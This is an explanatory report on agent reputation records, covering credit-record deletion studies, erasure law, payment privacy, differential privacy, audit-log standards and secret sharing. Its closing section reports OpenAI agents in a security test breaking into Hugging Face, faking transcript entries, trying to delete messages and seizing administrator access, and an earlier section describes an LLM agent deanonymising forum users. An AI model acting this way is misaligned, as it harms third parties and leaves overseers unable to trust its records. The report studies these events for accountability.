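Elul and Gottardi model how deleting defaults from borrowers' records affects their effort. Some borrowers are permanently riskier than others but can reduce their risk by working harder. The prospect of deletion weakens their incentive to avoid a first default. After a default, though, deletion gives them a good reputation to protect again, and the lower interest rate that comes with it makes success more rewarding. The gain can outweigh the loss if effort isn't too burdensome and there aren't too many risky borrowers. Never reporting defaults is best only in extreme cases.

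Unlike Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, Elul and Gottardi see no benefit in deleting successes. They also argue that governments have to impose deletion, since no lender would willingly ignore a default it could see.

### Who pays for a clean slate

When lenders can't distinguish people who defaulted from people who didn't, they treat both as average risks. That helps the first group and hurts the second. Chile provided a large test in February 2012, when a new law made credit bureaus stop reporting existing defaults for anyone who owed less than about $5,000 in total. This cleared the files of 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. Bureaus still recorded new defaults.

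In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019) trained a computer model to predict each bank customer's risk of default, first with the deleted records and then without them. Without them, 61% of people looked riskier than before. Relative to people whose predicted risk stayed the same, borrowing rose by about 12% among people who now looked safer and fell by 6.4% among those who now looked riskier. The second group was larger, so total borrowing fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months.

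Poorer customers with small loans lost most if they had not defaulted but otherwise resembled those who had. Median interest rates on small loans rose about five percentage points from 26%, while rates on large loans didn't change. Co-author Seth Zimmerman says in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that policies restricting information often "hurt the kinds of people you intend to help".

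A smaller change in the United States had a similar side effect. In 2017, credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from their reports. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people who lost such a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from groups in which the records had been common.

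Chile's results are strong evidence against a general amnesty but weaker evidence about a time limit. The law deleted recent defaults along with old ones, and recent defaults are the ones lenders most need to see. The study also leaves out possible benefits outside the credit market, such as making it easier to find a job.

### What happens to the people whose records disappear

US bankruptcies disappear from credit reports after about ten years whatever the borrower has done since, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of deletion. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market*, Musto (2004) followed about 44,000 people with a bankruptcy on file in July 1994 and 20,000 without one.

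Former bankrupts with otherwise fairly good files gained the most. When the bankruptcy left their files, their credit scores overtook those of 19% of the general population. In the year of the deletion, credit card limits for people with middling or better scores rose by $1,100 to $1,800 beyond the usual trend.

The improvement in scores didn't last. By September 1997, people whose bankruptcies had disappeared scored about eight points lower than their original scores would have predicted. They also owed about $8,200 more than expected and were more likely to be behind on payments. Musto concludes that deletion led lenders to give these borrowers too much credit.

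Elul and Gottardi interpret the same results differently. In their model, people with deleted defaults are also riskier than others with the same score, yet deletion can leave society better off. Musto found that an old bankruptcy still contained useful information, but his data don't establish whether the harm from losing it exceeded the value of a fresh start.

Sweden's main credit bureau made a much smaller change in October 2003. Until then, it deleted missed payments at the end of the calendar year in which they became three years old, so they stayed on file for about 42 months on average. After the change, it deleted each one after exactly 36 months. The files had no dates, so lenders saw roughly the yes-or-no flag that Bhaskar and Thomas recommend.

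Bos and Nakamura (2014) found in *Should Defaults Be Forgotten* that lenders began demanding better credit scores once the government announced the change. They also compared people who had waited about 41 months for a clean file with people who had waited 36. The main sample had only 263 such people, but a sample of pawnshop customers had more than 4,600. Among the pawnshop customers, those who had waited 36 months were more likely to miss another payment one to two years after deletion.

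Even so, missed payments across the population fell slightly, and unsecured lending grew. Unlike the Americans, people whose records disappeared kept most of the improvement in their scores for at least two years. Bos and Nakamura suggest that a missed payment in Sweden, which could be a forgotten bill or a parking ticket, reveals less about someone than a bankruptcy does.

The evidence for the whole population is weaker than the comparison of waiting times, because lending was already rising before the change. Bos and Nakamura conclude only that they can't rule out that the shorter period was better. Still, it seems reasonable to delete minor lapses, such as a single late cancellation, sooner than serious ones.

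### Retention limits and the right to erasure

Musto explains that US law requires credit bureaus to stop reporting bankruptcies after ten years and other negative information after seven. These limits apply only to bureaus, so a bank may refuse a former customer over a 12-year-old default in its own files. Bos and Nakamura note that Finland and Norway instead delete the record of a missed payment as soon as the person pays.

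The GDPR sets no general time limit for keeping personal data. It requires organisations to erase the data once they no longer need it for its original purpose, but how long that is can be disputed. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on one such dispute the same day as the SCHUFA scoring case. German courts can release people from their remaining debts after insolvency, and a public register shows this for six months. SCHUFA and other credit bureaus copied the entries and kept them for three years under an industry code.

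The Court of Justice of the European Union held that private credit bureaus may not keep records of a person's release from debt after insolvency longer than the public register, which kept them for six months (*The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). The court reasoned that the release is meant to let people re-enter economic life, and a bureau that uses the record against them for years defeats that purpose. After six months, people can demand deletion. Before then, they can object, and the bureau must erase the record unless it shows overriding legitimate grounds for keeping it.

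The ruling gives little guidance on how long a bureau could keep a record of an agent's late cancellation, because there is no public register of cancellations to compare it with. It does suggest that an industry can't settle the question just by writing its own code of conduct.

### Ledgers that cannot forget

A blockchain has no ordinary way to delete an entry. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, which the EU's privacy regulators adopted in final form in July 2026, say that organisations still can't assume a blockchain's lifetime is a suitable retention period. If they need personal data for less time than that, they should not put it on the chain unless they can later delete it or make it anonymous.

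This is a serious problem for ERC-8004's registry, where a revoked rating is flagged but stays visible. Under the guidelines, a later entry can sometimes correct an earlier one, but not when the person is entitled to erasure. A blockchain address also counts as personal data under the guidelines if somebody can connect it to an identifiable person. The travel program's address would qualify once a hotel matched it to the guest, though the address of a large company's purchasing agent might not.

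The traveller may also not know whom to ask for erasure. The Board says responsibility depends on who decides how and why the data is used, and that in some public blockchains the people running the computers could be responsible. It encourages them to form a legal body that can take responsibility.

The Board prefers keeping the data elsewhere and putting only a cryptographic commitment on the chain. Someone can use the commitment to check the data while it exists, but the commitment reveals nothing once the owner deletes the data and the random number that hides it. A plain fingerprint of a booking would be too weak, because someone could try every likely combination of hotel, date and price until one matched. Encryption is also weaker than a commitment, because someone may eventually break it while the encrypted data is still on the chain.

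Companies that calculate scores from a public ledger could agree to ignore old failures, but that wouldn't have the benefits of deleting them, because any hotel could still read the ledger and refuse agents with old failures. Such refusals ended trade in the invented market.

### A period for agents

Evidence from credit markets applies only indirectly to agents whose operators replace the underlying model every few months, so any retention period for their records has to be inferred. A sensible rule would probably depend on whether the software, the user or the operator caused the failure.

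After a software fault, the old ratings can count for less as the new version receives its own, but someone has to decide how many new ones are enough. If a version caused upheld disputes in 1% of bookings, it would have only about a 5% chance of completing 300 bookings without one. Completing 300 without an upheld dispute is therefore decent evidence that the rate is below 1%. A popular agent could reach that number within hours by combining bookings from all its users, without publishing any one person's trips.

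The user's habits don't change when the model does, and a yes-or-no flag covering the past 12 months seems a reasonable starting point for recording them. Bhaskar and Thomas note that Amazon also summarises its sellers' performance over 12 months. The travel program's upheld dispute is five months old, so the flag would disappear in seven months, and the traveller would no longer have to choose between explaining the hospital admission and looking unreliable.

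A record of theft by an operator should last long enough to make the theft unprofitable. The operator in the deposit example earns $1,000 a month and discounts future income by 1% a month. If it can't change its name and nobody deals with it while the record lasts, a nine-month record is enough to deter an $8,000 theft. Deterring a $50,000 theft would take 69 months, or almost six years.

Sometimes agents change too quickly for any period to work. If both monthly chances of change in the invented market tripled, an agent that was reliable last month would have only a 70% chance of being reliable now. The hotel would just break even on the agents with the best recent records and lose money on any wider group, so it would do better to ask for a deposit.

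## Whether removing names protects the user

Deleting old entries leaves less to find, but recent ones can still show where the user went and what they bought. Many proposals therefore leave out the user's name. A registry can list an agent under a pseudonym, or publish only totals and averages. Whether that is private enough depends on what a reader already knows about the user, and colleagues, relatives and hotels often know quite a lot.

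### Matching a few known facts

Suppose a booking company releases the records of a million travellers, with a random number in place of each name. Every record lists cities and dates. A colleague remembers that the travel program's user spent the night of 3 March in Leeds. If one record in 1,000 includes that stay, about 1,000 other travellers match. If the colleague also remembers a second stay, equally common and unrelated to the first, about one other traveller matches both. A third such stay almost certainly leaves none. The colleague can then read the rest of the user's record, including the room that the program cancelled on the day the user went into hospital.

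Real trips aren't independent, so the exact numbers would differ, but researchers have found that very few facts are enough to single someone out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the classic results. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and gender together could single out 87% of Americans. De Montjoye and colleagues found that four records of place and time singled out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. They later found a similar problem in credit card purchases, which look much more like an agent's bookings. Narayanan and Shmatikov used a handful of film preferences to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb.

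Even when a few facts single out a record, an observer can put a name to it only if they know those facts about a particular person. A hotel has at least one such fact about every guest, and a large chain may have a dozen.

### Comments are easier to match than numbers

This kind of matching used to require structured data or hours of an investigator's time. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the investigator. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%) and picked the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

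These users hadn't tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. They also tested the agent on Anthropic's published interviews with scientists, which were partly redacted. The agent identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, although the team had to judge for themselves whether each match was right.

For larger numbers of accounts, the researchers built a system that extracts clues from the text, searches for similar profiles, compares the best candidates and estimates how likely its match is to be correct. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the system linked 45.1% of the Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile. An adaptation of the older technique linked 0.1%.

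A language model can learn little about a user from a list of scores, but many rating systems for agents also collect comments. Fifty comments about one agent's errands might mention a home city, an employer's travel policy and a food allergy. Deleting the user's name from each comment wouldn't help much, because the details could identify the user when combined, even if no single comment does. Dropping the comments would be safer, but free-form messages produced some of the best cooperation in experiments with language models.

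### Payments that anyone can read

Agents' payments can form a second record, even if nobody meant them to. In x402, a protocol for payments by software, an agent requests something from a website, the site returns a price, and the agent signs a payment, usually in digital dollars. A company called a facilitator then submits the payment to a blockchain, where anyone can see the paying and receiving accounts, the amount and the time.

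Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, collected 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base by 491,587 accounts over 280 days. To measure real demand, they grouped accounts funded from the same source and matched recipients' addresses to services in a public catalogue run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Somebody curious about one customer could take the same two steps. The first suggests which accounts belong together, and the second can show that a payment went to, say, a service that looks up drug interactions.

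For now, these payments probably expose few ordinary people. Ling and colleagues found that 85% of them went in a circle or stayed within a group of linked accounts. Of the $44.1 million paid, only about $188,000 demonstrably reached a service in the catalogue. Shared funding can also link strangers who use the same wallet company. Xiong and colleagues found that a payment doesn't always show which agent received it.

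An observer still has to connect an account to a person. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists three sources of clues: dealings with centralised services, patterns in the payments, and network traces such as internet addresses. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that Meiklejohn and colleagues grouped Bitcoin addresses that spent money together and linked the groups to real exchanges and markets. It adds that such tracing now happens on an industrial scale.

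A hotel could identify the user without any of these techniques. If the travel program pays from its usual account and the guest shows a passport at the front desk, the hotel can look up everything else that account has paid for. It can also read any ratings the account has posted on ERC-8004.

*AESP* (2026) proposes a payment protocol in which agents would use a new address for every transaction. Like pseudonyms that differ by site, new addresses prevent the easiest matches, but *AESP* acknowledges that timing, amounts and counterparties may still link the addresses. A new address also starts without a reputation, so the agent would need some private way to transfer its record to each new one.

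An x402 payment discloses more than the ledger records. According to Stantchev (2026), in *Hardening x402*, the agent also sends the seller and the facilitator a web address, a description and a reason for the payment, all in plain text. These can contain names, email addresses or identity numbers. He built a filter to remove them and tested it on 2,000 made-up requests. About 97% of what it flagged was personal, and his overall score implies that it caught about 83% of the personal details. If each miss were independent, an agent that sent ten such details through the filter would have a more than 80% chance of leaking at least one.

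### What an observer could learn

Payments can reveal an illness without any medical records. McMenamin and Grigor's *PrivateX402* gives the example of a user who allocates 80% of a budget to a medical research agent and 20% to one that looks up pharmacies. An observer who sees only the payments can guess that the user is ill. If someone's agent pays for salary data and a CV check, then books one night near a competitor's head office, their employer could guess that they are looking for a job.

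An observer may be able to learn about a user without a public ledger. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* describes a 2025 attack in which an eavesdropper uses patterns in a person's internet traffic to recognise which agents they use, then infers sensitive traits from the mix of agents over time.

A more everyday worry is that sellers could use the records to charge the user more. A hotel that sees three payments of $180 for similar rooms has little reason to offer its own for $120. Records of negotiations would be worse for the user. A seller normally has to guess when a stranger will give in, but an agent's history might show that it nearly always accepts the second offer.

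The same information could help a thief choose a target. Stantchev describes a malicious site that quotes an inflated price, which an agent without a spending limit pays. A thief planning this could search public payments for accounts that hold plenty of money and have overpaid before. Knowing which software operates an account would also help. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) tests ways for a website to identify that software. The researchers ran each web agent 30 times on the same task and recorded how it set up its connection, requested pages and behaved in the browser.

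In October 2026, MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks for AI hardware and software, published a draft list of 25 ways in which agents can mishandle personal information. Rijo (2026), in *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*, reports that the draft sorts them into five domains and adds a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the harm it causes. MLCommons wants agents to use only the data needed for a task, and warns that an agent can compromise privacy even when its answers reveal nothing private. It plans to turn the list into tests in 2027, so buyers can't yet use it to compare agents.

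### Coarser and later records

The booking company could publish the month of each stay instead of the night. If about 3% of travellers then match each fact, three facts leave about 27 other candidates instead of none. The colleague could not pick out the right record, but someone who knew five facts probably still could. Coarser dates are still worthwhile, because a hotel rarely needs the exact night to judge a guest's reliability.

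Even when a record gives only averages instead of a list of ratings, two averages can reveal a rating added between them. Suppose an agent has 20 ratings between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.90. The next day it has 21, with an average of 0.857. The total was 18 before (20 × 0.90) and is still 18 (21 × 0.857), so the new rating was 0. Anyone who knows which hotel the user left that morning knows who complained. Rounding to one decimal place would hide this rating, since both averages become 0.9, but another low rating could change the rounded average.

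Publishing ratings in monthly batches would hide where the user is now and prevent the kind of matching by time that identified eBay purchases. It wouldn't stop the colleague, who will still remember the trip to Leeds in June. It would also leave counterparties without a warning for up to a month. An agent that made a deal every ten minutes could cheat more than 4,000 of them before the first complaint appeared.

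### Adding noise to a rating

Rounding and delay work only if the observer doesn't know too much. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds whatever the observer knows. The publisher adds random noise to a result so that changing one person's data has only a limited effect on the chance of publishing any particular answer. Formally, a method *M* is differentially private with parameter ε if

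Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*]

for every set of possible results *S* and every two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data. A smaller ε means more privacy. When ε is 1, exp(ε) is about 2.72. An observer who thought a hotel equally likely to have given a 0 or a 1 could then become at most 73% sure of either after seeing the published result.

Take the average of *n* ratings between 0 and 1, where each rater gives one rating and the number of ratings is public. Changing one rating can move the average by at most 1/*n*. The standard method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large errors increasingly unlikely. Its scale, which is also the average size of the error, is the largest possible change divided by ε. With ε at 1, the scale is therefore 1/*n*:

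| Number of ratings | What the noise hides | Noise scale | 95% of errors are smaller than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | One rating | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2,000 | One rating | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| 20 | The whole record | 1 | 3 |
| 2,000 | The whole record | 1 | 3 |

For a booking service with 2,000 raters, this protection barely changes the average rating. With 20 raters, a true average of 0.90 could easily appear as 0.80. An error that size is tolerable for choosing a restaurant but awkward for a hotel with a 70% threshold. If one person could rate repeatedly, hiding a customer who had left ten ratings would take ten times as much noise.

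### When every entry concerns the same person

The methods in the first two rows of the table protect the raters, which is the right aim for a service with thousands of customers who each account for one rating. The travel program's ratings may come from 200 stays, but they all describe one traveller. Hiding a single rating makes it hard to tell whether the traveller missed a particular booking, but it doesn't hide whether they are generally reliable.

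To hide the traveller, the noise has to be large enough to mask a change in every rating. Such a change could move the average from 0 to 1, so the noise scale is 1 however many ratings there are. If a hotel accepted only guests with a published score above 0.7, it would turn away 37% of guests with perfect records and accept 25% of guests who had never turned up.

This limit comes from the definition of differential privacy, so a better way of adding noise wouldn't remove it. Suppose a hotel wants to refuse only 5% of guests with perfect records. With ε at 1, it can refuse the worst guests at most 2.72 times as often, or about 14% of the time, so it would have to accept about 86% of them or more.

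Raising ε to 5 makes the score useful again. The hotel would wrongly refuse about 11% of the perfect guests and wrongly accept under 2% of the worst ones. But the factor that limits what an observer can learn rises from 2.72 to 148, which is hardly a limit. A hotel consults a record to learn about a particular guest, which is what the noise would have to prevent.

Limiting who sees a personal agent's record, and which facts they see, therefore protects the user more than blurring the record for everyone. A proof shown to one hotel still reveals something about the traveller to that hotel, but not to their employer.

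### Publishing the score again

Even for a service with many customers, the guarantee weakens each time the publisher releases a new figure based on the same ratings. The ε values add up, so two releases with an ε of 1 have a combined ε of 2. After a week of daily releases, the total is 7, and the limiting factor, e^ε, has risen from 2.72 to about 1,100.

This happens because random errors cancel out. With 20 ratings, changing one rating moves the average by at most 0.05, which is about the size of a typical error in one release. An observer who averaged 100 releases, each with new noise, would reduce the typical error to about 0.007 and could clearly see a change of 0.05. Keeping the total for the week at 1 would require seven times as much noise in every daily figure, which means a scale of 0.35.

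A publisher can avoid this by repeating the same noisy figure until it has a new batch of ratings, then publishing a separate figure for the new batch. Each rating then affects only one release. The scores become less current, though, and small batches produce noisy figures. The publisher also has to keep the original ratings secret. Adding noise to a score calculated from ERC-8004 ratings would be pointless, because anyone can download them and calculate the exact average.

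### Agents that work for firms

Many agents work for businesses, which don't have personal details of their own to protect, such as an illness. If a translation service has 10,000 customers, they have a good reason to want to know how often it fails. Publishing its failure rate, with enough noise added to protect each rater, seems right even if the firm would rather keep it private.

Firms have a better claim to secrecy about what they buy. TACEO's *x402 privacy gap* warns that competitors can see how much each of a seller's customers pays per request. TACEO sells a product to fix this, but the ledger does show those payments. McMenamin and Grigor add that rivals could guess at a company's plans from large payments it made to a competitive intelligence agent shortly before a decision. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that an agent's blockchain activity can reveal an investor's portfolio and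 trading strategy.

A firm can keep records from its rivals and still show them to others. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that the details of agents' payments don't all need to be public, provided that the firm can reconstruct them and auditors or supervisors can see them where required.

PrivateX402 would hide some of the payments themselves. A user makes one deposit to cover many agents, pays each with privately signed receipts, and settles the total at the end. The public sees the size of the deposit and when the user settles, but not which agents got the money. The user must also put up collateral worth half the budget, and loses it if they cheat at settlement. The prototype works, but it uses a stand-in for the secure hardware the design relies on. One reader of the proposal pointed out that observers can still trace who made the deposit.

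The distinction between people and firms is less clear for very small firms. If a plumber works alone, the records of an agent that orders her parts and books her jobs are business records, but they also show how she spends her week. If the bookings stop for a month, competitors who see the records can guess that she is ill or short of work, whatever name is on the account.

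## Who may open the records after harm

The plumber could keep her agent's records from her competitors and still want somebody to read them if the agent ordered £5,000 of the wrong pipe. People disagree about whether such detailed records should exist. Without them, investigators may have nothing to examine. But thieves and governments could also get records kept for investigators, and most of the people in those records never harmed anyone. If an operator logs the travel program's 200 bookings so that it can explain one flooded bathroom, it also keeps the details of the 199 other stays.

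The hotel with the flooded bathroom needs to know what happened and who has to pay. An audit log can show what happened without naming anyone outside the investigation. The name of whoever has to pay can be sealed separately, so that opening it doesn't reveal the log. Different people could control access to the log and the name.

### From the request to the result

In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft written for the IETF, the internet standards body, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a common way to keep audit logs for agents. In one example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user wants a refund but can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake. The airline's log might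 record that it issued the ticket, but not what the user had asked for.

In the proposed design, everyone involved records their own part. There are four types of record, shown here with some invented details:

| Record | What it covers | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, answers, approvals and refusals | The user asks for a cheap flight |
| Action | What an agent did, recorded where it took effect | The airline's system issues a business-class ticket |
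| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and within what limits | The user's agent lets the agency's agent spend $300 |
| Authorisation transition | Changes in what an agent is allowed to do | The user approves a higher price, or never does |

A shared trace number links the records, and each record also points to the event that led to it. The delegation chain lists everyone the authority passed through, from the user to the airline's agent. Each party can add to the chain but can't remove or reorder earlier entries. If the user's agent passed on the $300 limit and the agency's agent didn't, an auditor can see that the agency is at fault.

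An agent that keeps its own log could leave out its mistakes. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want an auditing service separate from the user, the agent and the tools to keep the records and sign them with its own key. The airline also records the request as it arrived, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of it.

The recorder then registers important records with an append-only log. The log's operator can add entries but can't change old ones or show different auditors different versions. The operator gives the recorder a signed receipt for each entry, so if the agency later rewrites its instructions, the new version won't match the registered one. A receipt shows only that a record existed, not that it was accurate, so the design also allows for evidence from secure hardware about which software was running when the recorder made the record.

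Companies could save money by storing their own agents' records and exchanging copies with the companies they deal with. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow this but say it requires more trust in the operator. Relying on the operator seems acceptable for a misbooked flight, when the other companies have copies, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that mostly works inside one company.

### What a sealed record reveals

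These logs could contain almost everything a user would want to keep private, including requests, the data an agent handled and sometimes its reasoning. To protect this content, Kühlewind and Birkholz mainly propose storing it elsewhere and registering only its hash, the short fingerprint described earlier. Whoever holds the content can then restrict access to it and delete it on schedule. The fingerprint needs to include a random number, as on a blockchain, so that nobody can guess the content.

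Even a hash shows that an interaction took place around a certain time. How much this reveals probably depends on who registers the hash. Entries from a recorder that serves only the plumber show when she works, whereas one more entry from a recorder that serves 100,000 users reveals very little about any of them.

The trace number can reveal more because it travels with the task from one company to the next. Two services that compare trace numbers can tell that they worked on the same task. The information attached to the number shows roughly how big the task is, how it branched and who handled it earlier, at least under a pseudonym. If the travel program booked a hotel and a hospital appointment as part of one task, the hotel might learn about the hospital without seeing any medical details. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that companies already use similar tracing data to profile accounts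 and that such data can help attackers scout a target.

To limit this, they suggest that the agent could encrypt the identifiers so that only a particular auditor can read them, or use a different identifier with each service. When a task leaves a company, the company could replace the delegation chain with a meaningless code and keep the key.

Hashes and company-specific codes both make the investigation depend on somebody's cooperation. If the operator deletes the content it stores, the hash proves that a record existed but can't restore it. If only one company can translate its code, the auditor needs help from that company, which may be the one at fault. Encrypting the identifiers for an auditor avoids both problems, but somebody has to choose the auditor before anything goes wrong, and the auditor's key becomes worth stealing. For personal agents, giving an auditor the key still seems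 better than leaving it with the operator, especially if several people share control of the auditor's key.

Kühlewind and Birkholz name three problems that their design doesn't solve. A service can refuse to record what happened on its side, the operators of all the parts can collude, and the log doesn't make the underlying model pursue the goals people intend. The first problem is probably the most common, since a hotel that suspects its own pipes caused the flood has little reason to record that.

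The draft also doesn't settle who may read the records. It lists rules for searching them, with privacy controls, as optional future work, and defers advice on redaction and on how long to keep records.

### A second attempt at the IETF

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request to the IETF for a "birds of a feather" session on forming a working group. The IETF uses these sessions to find out whether a problem is clear enough and whether enough engineers want to work on it. The proponents, Kühlewind, Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft, expected about 100 people to attend.

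In the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, engineer Thomas Fossati had already pointed out that the proposal overlapped quite a lot with the work of existing groups, including those on software identity and delegated permissions. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July without publishing a reason.

Kühlewind and Birkholz revised the architecture in September, and the proposal got its session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF's agenda ruled out presentations of detailed solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of what the group should cover. It also included talks on use by ordinary users, use by companies setting up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. Flanagan wrote that much of the discussion about agents at the meeting was familiar, because standards groups have worked on delegation,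 accountability and privacy for decades.

It isn't yet clear whether the session will lead to a working group. The architecture is still a draft by two individuals. The draft has no formal standing and will expire in March 2027 unless they update it.

### Logs that the law requires

European law will require some logs whether or not the IETF agrees on a format. The EU AI Act of 2024 applies its logging rules to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the systems are working.

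The company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, provide otherwise. Regulators can demand access to the provider's logs if they give a reason.

These duties were supposed to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The new date for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts, is 2 August 2028.

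Booking hotels isn't on the Act's high-risk list, so the travel program would probably not be covered. If it were, its operator could delete the log of the late cancellation next month, when the cancellation will be six months old. That would be good for the traveller's privacy, but six months may be too short if a harm takes longer to notice, as when an agent has been turning down qualified job applicants for a year.

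The Act also doesn't require an independent recorder or an append-only log. A company under investigation could therefore be the only one holding the evidence, and a regulator might have no way to tell whether anything was missing.

### Splitting the key to a name

A log can show that the guest left the tap running but not who the guest was. The hotel could get the name through identity binding, Chan and colleagues' hidden link between an agent and a person or company.

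If a single intermediary holds the name, one bribe or one hack can expose it. Cryptographers can instead split the power to reveal the name among several people, so that none of them can do it alone. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To let any two of three people recover a secret number, someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two people can use their points to redraw the line and find the number, but one person can't, because any number of lines pass through a single point.

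In a small example that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, suppose the secret is 7 and the line rises by 5 at each step. The three people get 12, 17 and 22. The first two can subtract 12 from 17 to find the slope, 5, and then subtract 5 from 12 to get the secret, 7. Someone who has only the 12 learns nothing about the secret, since every secret from 0 to 22 fits some line through that point. To require three people instead of two, the scheme uses a curve instead of a line.

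The key that decrypts names would be split among a group of key-holders. It's safer if nobody ever reassembles it, because whoever did could read every name. The travel program could encrypt the traveller's name separately for each booking, using the group's public key. It would add a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted name matches one that a recognised issuer has checked, so it couldn't encrypt a made-up name.

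After the flood, the hotel would send the key-holders the encrypted name from that booking, along with its evidence. Each key-holder who agreed to the request would apply their share of the key to that name only and return a partial result. With enough partial results, the hotel could read the name. The names on the other 199 bookings would stay encrypted.

The number of people who must agree matters a great deal. Suppose that each key-holder has a 5% chance of being hacked or corrupted during the year, and a 10% chance of being unavailable when a request arrives. If these risks are independent, the results are:

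| Who must agree | Chance that wrongdoers can open names | Chance that nobody can answer a valid request |
|---|---|---|
| The only key-holder | 5% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five key-holders is both safer and more reliable than relying on one. Requiring all five almost rules out abuse, but the hotel would often be unable to find out who flooded the bathroom. The figures are far too optimistic if one event can affect several key-holders at once, for instance because they all use the same software or answer to the same government.

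### Pressure, theft and silence

In 1993, the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while letting investigators with legal authority listen in. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Splitting the key offered some protection against a single dishonest official, but much less against the government, which ran both agencies.

Choosing key-holders from different countries would make it harder for one government to force them to open records, though governments can cooperate, or ban agents whose key-holders don't obey them. Some court orders serve people who were harmed, such as a hotel that needs one to get its repairs paid for. A bigger danger is that the list of acceptable reasons for opening records grows over time, as it did for credit reports when employers started buying them. Enough key-holders acting together could also reveal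 names in secret, because the cryptography leaves no public trace. A rule requiring them to tell the user after each opening works only if they follow it.

South Korea tried something close to identity binding for online comments. From 2007, a law required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted, though users could still post under a pseudonym. In July 2011, hackers stole data on about 35 million users of two SK Communications sites. The Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the law in August 2012 for violating freedom of speech. The court found no sign that the law had meaningfully reduced illegal posts, and observed that users had moved to foreign sites.

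Splitting the keys would have made the names harder to steal, though not other data the sites held. It would do less for people who are afraid to speak. Someone whose agent contacts a journalist or looks up how to form a union has to trust today's key-holders and whoever replaces them, for as long as anyone has a copy of the encrypted name.

These objections are strong enough that agents shouldn't need a sealed name to read, search or post. The case for requiring one is stronger when an agent can cause losses that a deposit wouldn't cover. For example, a hotel could take a $140 deposit to cover a no-show, and require a sealed name only because a flood might cost thousands.

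### Investigating the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was already clear which company ran the agents, but outsiders couldn't see what they had done and why without OpenAI's records.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers got access. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. OpenAI didn't pay METR for the investigation, but gave it about $400,000 worth of free model usage.

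OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions about matters such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. They also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations to cover those causes too, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

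All the main records came from OpenAI. The researchers could ask for more data but couldn't search the company's systems themselves. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, plus the agents' transcripts, which showed their actions and unedited reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

At first the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the researchers back and used a simpler rule, including the agents that had used the main message board. That brought the total to about 1,300. The researchers then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts, and estimated from the results that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a useful check on OpenAI's selection,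 though the messages also came from OpenAI.

It was harder to know whether the records were accurate. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. The agents also tried to delete messages. The researchers found no successful attempt but couldn't rule one out, because agents had gained administrator access to the message system by 19 July and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until 20 July. OpenAI had also erased an earlier set of messages on 6 July, when it replaced that system to fix a security problem. An independent recorder and an append-only log, both out of the agents' reach, could have shown whether anyone changed the records after they were registered, but would have helped less with entries that were false from the start.

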